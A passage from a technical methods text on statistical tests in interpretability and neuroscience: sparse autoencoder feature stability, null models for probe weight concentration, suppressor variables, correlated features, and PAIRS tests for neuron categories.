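Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. This rule is easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's, since it ignores the encoder and allows two features to share a partner. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable fraction only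 to about 8%.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them harmed the reconstruction much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features of different runs spanned much the same region of activation space, so retraining seems to divide that region into different features. A claim that a particular unstable feature explains the classifier will probably fail in a new run, but a claim about how much of w the unstable features together can reconstruct may hold.

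Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable fraction fell sharply. Checking stability across seeds therefore detects an untrained network, whereas Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of features often fail to do so.

The figure also depends heavily on the set-up, including how much data the SAE was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched those of the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The reconstructions came close to those of the full run much earlier, so an SAE can reconstruct activations long before its features settle.

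Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries can reach good consistency. They pair the features of two dictionaries one to one and average the cosine similarities, ignoring sign. With suitable training choices, SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active reached about 0.80 on language-model activations. This figure is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 80% of the features recur.

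This score also has a chance level, because the pairing is chosen to give the best matches. Song and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, where a standard SAE scored 0.63 against the true features and an SAE with a fixed number of active features scored 0.97. Two unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE did little better than chance. On language-model activations, the chance level is much lower, at most about 0.15 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so a score of 0.80 there reflects real agreement.

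### Counting only live features

A dead feature never fires, so it cannot contribute to the classifier's score, but its decoder direction can still align with w by chance. Dead features also inflate M, which distorts the two chance levels by different amounts.

If 40% of a dictionary's 131,072 features are dead, about 78,600 are live. Excluding the dead features lowers the chance explained norm for ten features only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.6%, but raises the chance top-ten share from 0.13% to 0.21%. A researcher who computes the observed share over live features but uses the null for the full dictionary would find almost every random direction significantly concentrated.

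During training, Gerasimov and colleagues treat a feature as dead if it has not fired for more than 20 batches in a row, or about 164,000 tokens, and then give it an extra incentive to become useful. Bricken and colleagues reset the weights of such features. These rules are meant for repairing a dictionary, and using them for a final tally would count as dead a feature that fires on one token in a million.

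Live features can be counted by running the trained SAE on a large sample of text and recording how often each feature fires. A feature that fires on a fraction f of tokens has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/f tokens, so catching a feature that fires once per million tokens with that probability takes 3 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose used 10 million. Features that never fire, or that fire less often than a stated rate, should be removed before any alignment is computed, and the observed result and the null should use the same remaining features.

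The text used to count live features should resemble the data that the classifier will see. For example, a feature that fires on computer code is live on general text but dead on a set of true and false statements about cities. The count on general text is the natural choice for a claim about the direction w, but only features that fire on a particular dataset can matter for a claim about the score on that dataset.

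### Repeating the test across widths and seeds

1. Choose the dictionaries before looking at w. Three widths that span at least a factor of eight, and three or more seeds at one of them, are a reasonable minimum. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues released a set of SAEs for studying splitting, with widths from 16,384 to about 524,000 in steps of two and the same sparsity setting throughout. These SAEs cannot replace a test across seeds, because every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team. Testing other seeds means training new SAEs.

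2. Record the average number of active features per token for each dictionary. If it differs between widths, add a comparison at one width with two sparsity settings.

3. Count the live features of each dictionary with one rule and one text sample.

4. Fix k in the narrowest dictionary. In the wider ones, report the result both for the same k and for the number of features that connect to the original k.

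5. Compute the explained norm with the same pursuit method everywhere.

6. Give each dictionary its own null. Draw 999 random directions and run the pursuit on each, with the same live features and the same k. Using the learned dictionary here is safer than the formula, because learned features overlap more than random ones do. A second run with a random dictionary of the same live size checks the code, since its average should be close to the formula's value.

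7. Check whether the chosen features recur. For each one, count the other seeds that contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting this kind of stability alongside the reconstruction loss.

8. Report every dictionary, including those where the result failed. A full report might read: "With k = 10, the explained norm exceeded chance by 21, 18 and 16 points at the three widths and by 17 to 20 points across five seeds. Six of the ten features recurred in every seed." If the excess holds up but the features change, the evidence supports the claim that w is concentrated in dictionaries of this kind, but not the claim that these ten features explain it. If the excess appears at only one width, the claim should name that width.

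## How correlated features change the result

The top-k share counts each unit or feature separately, but the activations of real units are correlated, and learned features often point in similar directions. Correlation can put weight on a unit that carries no signal, split one signal's weight among many units, or make a single direction look like many features. The isotropic null does not account for these effects, so a test that uses it can produce both false positives and false negatives for concentration.

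### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose unit 1 records a signal plus noise, and unit 2 records only the same noise. In a brain recording, the signal might be the experimental condition and the noise a heartbeat. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Half of the total squared weight is then on a unit with no signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to show that a large weight is not evidence that a unit carries the signal.

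Unit 2's misleading share of the squared weight can be much larger than half. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows that, ignoring sign, the ratio of unit 2's weight to unit 1's equals the ratio of the noise strength in unit 1 to that in unit 2. If the noise is three times as strong in unit 1, the weights are 1 and −3, and unit 2 holds 90% of the squared weight. Multiplying each weight by its unit's standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. In the first example, if the noise has four times the variance of the signal, unit 2 still holds 44% of the total after the rescaled weights are squared and summed.

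Statisticians call unit 2 a suppressor variable. Accuracy tests do not identify it as a suppressor, because the classifier is less accurate without it. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one unit's values across examples and measures how much accuracy falls. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that this method assigns importance to a suppressor that is positively correlated with the informative unit.

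Two imaginary recordings of 100 neurons show how the isotropic null can mislead in either direction:

- The signal is equally strong in 99 neurons, which also share one source of noise and have some independent noise of their own. Neuron 100 records only the shared noise. The best weights are 1 on each of the 99 neurons and −99 on neuron 100, which therefore holds 99% of the squared weight. The test rejects the null as strongly as it can, but the neuron that stands out is the only one without the signal.
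- One neuron carries the signal mixed with nine separate sources of noise, and nine other neurons each record one of those sources. The best weights are 1 and nine values of −1, so the top-1 share is 10%. About 12% of random directions have a top-1 share at least that high, so the test finds no concentration, although a single neuron carries the entire signal.

### From weights to activation patterns

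Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how the signal appears in each unit. For a single classifier the formula is

a = Σv / Var(score),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data and v is the weight vector. Entry i of the pattern is the covariance between unit i and the score, divided by the variance of the score. It is the average change in unit i when the score rises by one.

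In the two-unit example, suppose the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, so the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying Σ by the weights (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 for unit 1 and 4 − 4 = 0 for unit 2, so the pattern is nonzero only for unit 1. In the imaginary recordings, the pattern is spread evenly over the 99 neurons that carry the signal in the first case, and is nonzero only for the single informative neuron in the second.

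Haufe and colleagues also tested the conversion on simulated recordings with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The signal and the distractor each appeared in two corners of the grid, one of which they shared. Over 100 datasets, the weights of a logistic regression trained without a penalty had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. The average was 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

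All the classifiers put large weights on the corner that contained only the distractor, consistently across datasets, so retraining on new samples would not have shown that these weights were misleading. An L1 penalty doesn't help either, because sparse weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and dense weights can extract a signal present in only one.

The same gap between weights and patterns appears in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine similarity between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a median cosine of 0.99.

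The near-identity arises because the weights of an unpenalised linear discriminant classifier are Σ⁻¹ times the difference of the class means. Multiplying them by Σ gives back that difference, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out, so in this case a researcher can compute the pattern without training a classifier.

The pattern also needs a different null from the weights. If we train a least-squares classifier on shuffled labels and convert its weights to a pattern, we get a difference of means between two random groups of examples. We should therefore compare a pattern's top-k share with that of covariance-matched directions, even though they are the wrong null for the least-squares weights.

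### Objections from brain data

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that misleading weights are rarely large in practice. They used five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy, keeping the 38 electrodes with clean recordings. They divided the recording into trials of two made-up conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition, varying the signal's strength and the number of electrodes. They trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked which electrodes received the most weight.

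Electrodes without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

This is good evidence that the problem is not universal, but it comes from only one patient's recording. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which cause the problem in Haufe and colleagues' argument. A strong signal does not fully protect against the problem. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class means differ by about three standard deviations on unit 1 and not at all on unit 2. The noise in the two units is strongly correlated, and the best classifier gives unit 2 twice the weight of unit 1, or 80% of the total squared weight.

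In *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2025) criticised the use of activation patterns to interpret linear models. They trained two linear models to predict people's ages from 2,600 brain scans. One could use only a box around the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their activation patterns looked very similar, and each highlighted regions that its model could not use.

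The pattern depends on the weights only through the scores, so two classifiers with the same scores have the same pattern even if they use different units. The pattern can therefore show that a property appears in a few units, but not that the classifier relies on them. The weights are the right evidence for that second claim, though some of them may only be cancelling noise.

A pattern also includes anything else that differs between the classes. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mean differences for six properties of a model's internal state. In Qwen3-235B, a single axis accounted for 96.1% of the variation among them, apparently because all six reflected that the prompt had been modified. The probes' weight directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05. This is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation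 that the probes capture structure that mean differences would miss, because random directions in such a large space would also be nearly orthogonal.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) places the weights and the pattern in one family of directions with a single adjustable parameter, which allows choices between the two. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the background is correlated with the type of bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the weights towards the pattern.

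### Copies of a unit under a penalty

Suppose the target is the sum of two independent signals, A and B, each with variance 1 and each recorded by one unit. A classifier gives the two units equal weights, so each has 50% of the squared weight. If ten identical copies replace unit A, any ten weights that add up to 1 predict equally well, but a small ridge penalty selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares, 0.1 on each copy. Their squares add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for unit B, so signal A's share of the squared weight falls from 50% to 9%, although A is as useful as before.

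A stronger penalty reverses the result. With penalty λ, the total weight on the ten copies is 10/(10 + λ) and the weight on B is 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty shrinks the weight on B much faster.

| Ridge penalty λ | Ten copies' share of squared weight | Unit B's share | Correlation of score with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 9% | 91% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 0.82 |
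| Very large | 91% | 9% | 0.77 |

The isotropic null gives the wrong answer here as well. Under a small penalty, unit B has 91% of the squared weight, and fewer than one in 50,000 random directions over these 11 units put that much on a single unit. But retraining on shuffled labels with the same penalty gives a p-value of about 0.5. The retrained classifiers also divide A's total weight among ten copies, so B's share reaches 91% whenever its weight is larger in magnitude than that total, which happens half the time.

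If B also has ten copies, the error is in the other direction. Each of the 20 units has 5% of the squared weight, whereas the largest entry of a random direction over 20 units has about a quarter of its squared weight. The classifier therefore looks more spread out than any random direction, even though it depends on only two signals. Shuffling the labels does not help, because a ridge penalty gives identical copies equal weights, so no single unit can exceed 10%. The concentration is visible only when the copies of each signal are counted together.

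The lasso penalises a least-squares fit by the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), so every split of A's weight among the copies gives the same penalty. The fitting algorithm may put all the weight on one copy, and if the copies differ slightly, chance differences in the sample can decide which. The fit then has two nonzero weights, matching the number of signals, but the choice of copy means little. *Classification with correlated features* (2011) describes the same instability in genetic data, where many measurements are highly correlated and penalised logistic regression gives unreliable rankings.

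Milder penalties also changed the top 30 features of the logistic-regression probe from Tiwari and colleagues, which kept only about 4 of them under the strongest penalty. With a penalty a hundred times weaker than the strongest, the probe's list shared about 23 features with the unpenalised list (a Jaccard overlap of 0.62). With one ten times weaker, it shared about 18 (0.43). Training accuracy hardly changed, so it was no reason to prefer one list over another.

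Two random sets of 30 from 16,384 features would share 0.055 features on average. Even the overlap of 4 is about 70 times higher, and would be highly significant in a test against random selection. The lists still differ in 26 of their 30 features, so a significant overlap does not mean the features on a list are reliable. A report should show the lists from several penalties whose classifiers predict about equally well on new data, and from several resamples of the training examples.

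Correlation alone does not bias an unpenalised linear model. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) simulates two correlated features and an uncorrelated third feature of equal importance. A linear model with the right features ranked them correctly at every level of correlation, whereas a common importance measure for random forests overrated the correlated pair. But correlation makes the weights less precise. If two units have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Probes on wide layers often have fewer examples than units, so they need a penalty or some other rule to choose among many perfect fits.

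### Overlapping directions in a dictionary

Suppose w points exactly along one feature of a dictionary, and 20 other features each have a cosine of 0.9 with it. The squared alignments add up to 1 + 20 × 0.81 = 17.2, so the top-1 share is 1/17.2, or 5.8%, even though one feature explains the whole direction.

If the dictionary had only these 21 features, and the parts of the 20 that do not lie along w were at right angles to one another, a random direction would have an average top-1 share of about 18%. The isotropic test would therefore rank w among the least concentrated directions possible. In a dictionary of 16,384 features for a layer of 3,584 units, the test would reject the null, and the 21 features would account for about 79% of the summed squared alignments. This result would still be misleading, because a researcher might report that 21 features explain the classifier when she has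 counted one direction 21 times.

A feature's alignment with w is the sum of all the coefficients that rebuild w, each multiplied by the cosine between its own feature and the feature being aligned. A pattern is related to its weights in the same way. A joint least-squares fit reverses this mixing and gives a coefficient of 1 for the right feature and 0 for the other 20. Pursuit also works here because it selects the right feature at the first step, which leaves nothing to explain.

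Joint least squares has a unique solution only if no feature is a linear combination of the others, so a researcher has to select a small set of candidates first. The coefficients are also sensitive to errors in w when features overlap. If two unit-length features have a cosine of 0.9, an error of length 0.1 in w along the difference between them raises one coefficient by 0.22 and lowers the other by the same amount.

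Real dictionaries contain many such overlaps. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and called two features redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. They ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of the features had 1.64 times as many redundant links per feature as the average active feature (95% interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. Redundancy is therefore more common among the features that contribute most to the reconstruction, and probably to many classifiers' scores.

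Two features can be redundant even if they rarely fire together. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, but the features fired 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its next-word predictions (the cosine between the two effects was 0.94). A classifier aligned with one of these directions will usually be aligned with the other, but this redundancy would not be detectable from correlations between the features' activations.

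Other features overlap because they fire on the same inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranges the features of SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO, into hierarchies and compares the siblings under each parent. About 1,700 features for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a sibling with a Jaccard overlap above 0.5, meaning the two fired together on more than half of the inputs on which either fired. According to the paper, it is hard to distinguish very similar features automatically from truly redundant ones.

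Overlap can also cause false alarms when the null assumes independent features, as the formula for a random direction's top-k share does. In a dictionary of 16,384 features where every direction appears ten times, a random direction's ten best alignments are one alignment counted ten times. The top-ten share still averages about 0.8%, but it varies nearly three times as much between random directions as it would with independent features, so a cut-off meant to give 5% false alarms would give roughly 15%. Projecting the random directions onto the learned dictionary avoids this error.

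### Grouping before counting

Grouping correlated units or features before computing a top-k share deals with much of the problem:

1. Form the groups without using the labels or w. For units, join those whose activations have an absolute correlation above a fixed threshold, such as 0.7. For SAE features, use the cosine between decoder directions as well, since redundant features may never fire together. Require every pair in a group to pass the threshold. Otherwise a chain of similar pairs can join two features that have little in common.

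2. Measure each group as a whole. For units, add up weight times activation over the group for every example, and take the variance of this sum. Each group's share is its variance divided by the total over all groups. For dictionary features, use joint least squares to find how much of w's squared length the group can rebuild.

3. Use the same groups and the same measure on every null draw. Retraining on shuffled labels is the safest null for units. For dictionary features, apply the retrained weight directions to the learned dictionary.

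4. Repeat the analysis with a lower and a higher threshold, and with several penalties and resamples. Record how often each group is among the top k, instead of how often each unit is.

With ten copies of A and a small penalty, the copies together contribute 0.1 × 10 = 1 times the signal, so A's share returns to 50%. A group's share also accounts for weights that cancel. If two nearly identical units have weights of 5 and −5, each looks important on its own, but together they add almost nothing to the score. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) finds this pattern in a simulation of two features with conflicting effects, in which the features' joint importance falls to zero as their correlation approaches 1.

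In the two-unit noise example, the signal unit and the noise unit have a correlation of 0.89, so they form a single group whose contribution is exactly the signal. The group's share is then correct. It doesn't show which unit carries the signal, but the activation pattern does.

Grouping also improved recovery in Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's data. Averaging over each electrode, instead of comparing individual time points, raised the similarity between the weights and the true signal from 0.66 to 0.84 for one classifier and from 0.58 to 0.72 for the other. The electrodes were natural groups, fixed before the analysis. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) warns that groups estimated from the data require further work to keep confidence intervals accurate. A simple precaution is to form the groups on one half of the examples and run the test on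 the other half.

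## Testing for specialised neurons in brain recordings

Neuroscientists want to know whether a recorded population contains specialised groups of neurons, such as one for choices and another for rewards, or whether each neuron carries its own random mixture of the task variables. This question is broader than whether one decoder's weight is concentrated on a few neurons, but the answer affects how concentrated a decoder can be.

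Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, review methods for testing whether neurons are specialised. They call a neuron's selectivity mixed if more than one task variable changes its activity. Suppose an animal hears a tone and goes left or right depending on its pitch, while the experimenter varies which side gives the larger reward. A neuron with pure selectivity might respond to pitch alone, while a mixed one responds to both pitch and the side with the larger reward. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the two, and nonlinear if, for example, the neuron fires only for high tones when the right side gives the larger reward. Kaufman and colleagues describe mixed selectivity as the emerging norm in many brain areas.

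Random mixed selectivity is a narrower idea, in which the mixture varies from neuron to neuron without any grouping, as if each neuron had drawn its sensitivity to every variable from one common distribution. A population can be mixed without being random, for example if it has three groups of neurons, each with its own fixed mixture. Kaufman and colleagues call a population with groups categorical and one without them category-free, and they expect most real populations to lie between the two.

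### Neurons as points

The tests start from a table of average activity with one row per neuron and one column per experimental condition. Each column is the whole population's response to one condition, which is what a decoder works with. Each row is one neuron's response to all the conditions and can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per condition. Groups of specialised neurons would appear as clusters of points.

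The rows also determine a decoder's weights. In a difference-of-means classifier, a neuron's weight is the average of its row over one class of conditions minus the average over the other. If the rows are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, every weight is normally distributed, whatever the variances and correlations of that distribution. Random mixed selectivity therefore predicts the same top-k share as the isotropic null, provided the neurons are drawn independently and their weights have a mean of zero.

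If the weights of 515 neurons are normally distributed, the ten largest should account for about 14% of the sum of the squared weights. If only a quarter of the neurons carried the variable, and their weights were also normally distributed, the top ten would account for about 37%.

### The PAIRS test

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, tested for groups in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions from more than one sense. Their test is called PAIRS, short for projection angle index of response similarity. It checks whether neurons have closer neighbours than they would in a random population. *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* describes a typical version:

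1. For each neuron, join its average responses in all conditions into one list. In the mouse study this list had 246 numbers, covering the time course of the response in four types of trial and around the animal's first lick.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the few axes that capture most of the variation, and describe each neuron by its position on them. Eight axes captured over 90% of the variance.
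3. Compute the angle between every two neurons' vectors. Angles ignore length, so two neurons with the same pattern of response are at 0° even if one responds twice as strongly.
4. For each neuron, average the angles to its k nearest neighbours.
5. Take the median of these averages over all neurons.
6. Draw surrogate populations with the same number of neurons and dimensions, using Gaussian random numbers, and repeat steps 3 to 5 on each. The mouse study used 10,000 surrogates.

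A small median means that neurons come in look-alikes. The PAIRS index expresses the difference as a proportion:

index = (surrogate median − data median) / surrogate median.

It is 0 for a random population and 1 if every neuron has an exact copy.

The surrogates are essential because the median angle depends heavily on the number of neurons and dimensions. With a single nearest neighbour, the median is about 1.2° for 100 random neurons in two dimensions and about 47° for 515 random neurons in 16 dimensions.

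Raposo and colleagues found that task variables and the time courses of responses were distributed randomly across neurons, with no evidence that the neurons formed categories. They concluded that the parietal cortex is a single network that other areas read out in different ways as the animal's needs change.

### Why ePAIRS can change the verdict

Basic PAIRS compares the data with a round cloud of points, in which every direction is equally common. Real clouds are often elongated, because some variables affect the whole population more than others. In an elongated cloud, the points crowd into fewer directions, so the angles between neighbours are smaller even if there are no groups.

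The size of this effect is easy to calculate in two dimensions. Suppose each neuron's sensitivities to choice and to tone are independent and normally distributed, with a larger standard deviation for choice. The table gives the PAIRS index with one nearest neighbour.

| Ratio of standard deviations | PAIRS index without any groups |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.32 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.75 |

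Elliptical PAIRS (ePAIRS) draws its surrogates from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the data, so the surrogate clouds are elongated like the data. The same change turns the isotropic null for a weight direction into the covariance-matched one. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) applied ePAIRS to recordings from rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value.

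Kaufman and colleagues point out that the two tests are conservative in different directions. Elongation alone cannot make ePAIRS reject, so a rejection by ePAIRS is better evidence for groups than one by PAIRS. This makes Hirokawa and colleagues' positive result more convincing. PAIRS is also sensitive to elongation, so its failure to reject is better evidence for randomness, which makes Raposo and colleagues' negative result more convincing.

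The two tests coincide in a common set-up where principal component analysis treats the neurons as the variables. Each neuron then has a loading, or weight, on each component. The squared loadings on each component add up to 1, so if the loadings average about zero, the cloud has the same variance along every axis and there is no elongation to correct. *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* applied PAIRS to loadings on the first two components, with surrogates from a two-dimensional Gaussian. The mouse study instead used each neuron's projections onto the components, whose variances differ between components. A report should state which kind of vector the test used.

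### Conflicting results

Most later studies found evidence against random mixing:

| Study | Area | Test and result |
|---|---|---|
| Raposo and colleagues | Rat posterior parietal cortex | PAIRS, no evidence of groups |
| Hirokawa and colleagues | Rat orbitofrontal cortex | ePAIRS, groups |
| Onken and colleagues | Monkey orbitofrontal cortex | Comparison of two clusterings, groups |
| Hocker and colleagues | Rat lateral orbitofrontal cortex | PAIRS, closer neighbours than a Gaussian population |
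| Yang and colleagues | Mouse anterior lateral motor cortex | ePAIRS, p < 0.001 |
| Osako and colleagues | Mouse prefrontal and parietal cortex | ePAIRS, p < 0.001 in both |

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, studied two monkeys choosing between juices in different amounts. They placed each neuronal response on a sphere with one dimension per type of trial and grouped the responses with a clustering algorithm, without using the task variables. They then grouped the responses again around candidate variables, such as the value of the chosen juice, and measured how well the two groupings agreed beyond chance. Three kinds of variable gave the best match: the value of each offer, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose.

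In their data, as in many recordings, the responses are not independent. They had 1,008 neurons but 2,047 responses, because they counted a neuron's activity in each time window as a separate response. A response's nearest neighbour may therefore be the same neuron's response in another time window. A PAIRS test that treats the responses as independent will find close pairs even in a random population, so the surrogates should contain the same repeated measurements, or the test should use one vector per neuron.

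*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) used far more data. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited, and licked left or right. The researchers described each neuron's time course with 26 components, which captured 98% of the variance, and ePAIRS rejected a uniform distribution. They then divided 7,340 neurons into 94 clusters. Other clustering methods recovered 59 of these clusters, which contained 74% of the neurons, and a second dataset from 29 other mice gave a similar collection.

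Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, trained mice to compare two tones separated by a delay, wait again, and lick if the tones matched. They recorded 515 prefrontal and 241 parietal neurons and represented each neuron as a vector of 16 numbers, one for each combination of four trial types and four trial periods. Both populations differed from the Gaussian surrogates, but activity from before the first tone did not, so the grouping is related to the task. The parietal result conflicts only loosely with that of Raposo and colleagues, because the species, task and test all differ. Osako and colleagues described their parietal clusters as less specialised than the prefrontal ones, with two of the three responding to both tones and licking.

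### What the angle tests miss

Rejecting randomness does not show that neurons fall into separate groups. For example, 500 neurons might all respond to movement direction with the same bump-shaped curve and differ only in their preferred directions, which are spread at random around the circle. If the curve combines one wave per turn and two waves per turn in equal parts, the neurons occupy four dimensions with equal variance in each. The median angle to the nearest neighbour is about 0.4°, compared with 10.7° for random neurons in four dimensions, so the index is 0.96. PAIRS and ePAIRS both reject randomness as strongly as possible, even though the neurons form a smooth continuum with no separate groups.

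This matters for Yang and colleagues, because neurons that peak at different moments of a trial form a similar curve. The agreement between their two datasets does not rule out a continuum, since a continuum would also recur in new mice and an algorithm would divide it in similar ways. Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, found five clusters among 659 neurons using the gap statistic, which compares the quality of a clustering with that expected from data without clusters. The silhouette score, another common measure, was inconclusive, and on artificial data with five known clusters it indicated only two.

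A test based on the median angle can also make the opposite error and miss a small specialised group. Suppose that 51 of 515 neurons in 16 dimensions have identical responses and the rest are random. The identical neurons have angles of zero to their neighbours, but the median over all neurons falls only from about 47.2° to 47.0°, which is less than the ordinary difference between two surrogate populations. The test will usually miss the identical neurons, even though a decoder could depend on them completely. The distribution of angles over neurons would show them as a separate peak near zero.

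Kaufman and colleagues warn that all tests of this kind lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and recommend running a power analysis alongside them. For PAIRS, that means simulating populations with groups of a known size and tightness, adding realistic measurement noise, and counting how often the test detects the groups. Without this step, "no evidence of categories" may only mean that the recording was too small. But with thousands of neurons, even a slight departure from a Gaussian shape will give p < 0.001, so the PAIRS index is more informative than the p-value.

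Groups of neurons may also not correspond to the task variables. In Hocker and colleagues' data, all five clusters carried information about the rat's choice, the reward and the previous trial's outcome, though only one encoded reward history just before the choice. The clusters differed mainly in when they were active. So even when PAIRS rejects its null model, a decoder for choice may not concentrate its weight on one cluster.

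### Random and minimal selectivity

PAIRS and ePAIRS have a null hypothesis but no specific alternative. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, compared their data with two explicit models. They recorded 376 neurons in two macaques that were learning a rule from scratch. On each trial a monkey saw a colour and then a shape. Blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairs did not. Neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward, so the rule is an exclusive-or (XOR).

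A regression gave each neuron three coefficients, for its sensitivity to colour, to shape and to the XOR combination. In the random model, these coefficients follow a spherical Gaussian distribution. In the minimal model, neurons are strongly selective only for the XOR, which is all that the task requires. Wójcik and colleagues showed mathematically that the minimal model achieves the best performance with the least total activity. They measured how far the covariance matrix of the coefficients in the data was from the matrix expected under each model, with the total variance matched.

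Tests against the random model gave p-values of 0.32 and 0.999 in the first two stages of learning, and 0.028 and less than 0.001 in the last two. Over training, the population moved away from the random model and towards the minimal one. Decoding accuracy fell for colour and shape and stayed about the same for the XOR. The first principal component's share of the variance between conditions rose from 47% to 58%.

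The same neurons could support either account of the prefrontal cortex, depending on when the researcher recorded them. This may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since many use animals trained for a long time on one task. However, the researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, so the change was between successive samples of neurons and does not show that individual neurons changed their selectivity.

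Measurement noise makes any population look more random on this scale. Suppose the true coefficients follow the minimal model, with a variance of 1 for the XOR and 0 for the other two. If measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 to each coefficient, the variances become 1.49, 0.49 and 0.49, and the XOR's share falls from 100% to 60%. Comparisons between stages are therefore fair only with equal amounts of data, and Wójcik and colleagues used the same number of trials for each stage.

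The minimal model also shows a limit of ePAIRS. If every neuron responds only to the XOR, with normally distributed strengths, the data form an extremely elongated Gaussian cloud. The ePAIRS surrogates copy this shape, so the test finds nothing unusual, while PAIRS overwhelmingly rejects randomness. Both results are correct, because the population as a whole is specialised but its neurons do not divide into groups with different functions. The round cloud used by PAIRS is the better null for testing whether a population is devoted to a few variables, and the elongated one is better for testing whether different neurons have different functions.

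### Nulls for subspaces and whole populations

Raposo and colleagues also reported that the network's activity varied along different dimensions during decision and movement. Such claims are based on comparing subspaces, the sets of directions along which a population's activity varies in each period. The comparison needs a null model because two unrelated directions in a large population are nearly at right angles anyway.

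Suppose the activity of 100 neurons has a variance of 100 along each of five axes and a variance of 1 along each of the other 95. The squared cosine between two isotropic random directions averages 0.01. For two random directions drawn with the data's covariance, it averages about 0.13, because both usually lie mostly within the five high-variance axes. If the observed value for decision and movement is 0.05, the two periods appear to share more than chance under the isotropic null but less than chance under the covariance-matched null. To test a whole subspace, a researcher draws several covariance-matched directions, makes them orthogonal, and measures how much of the other period's variance they capture. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution.

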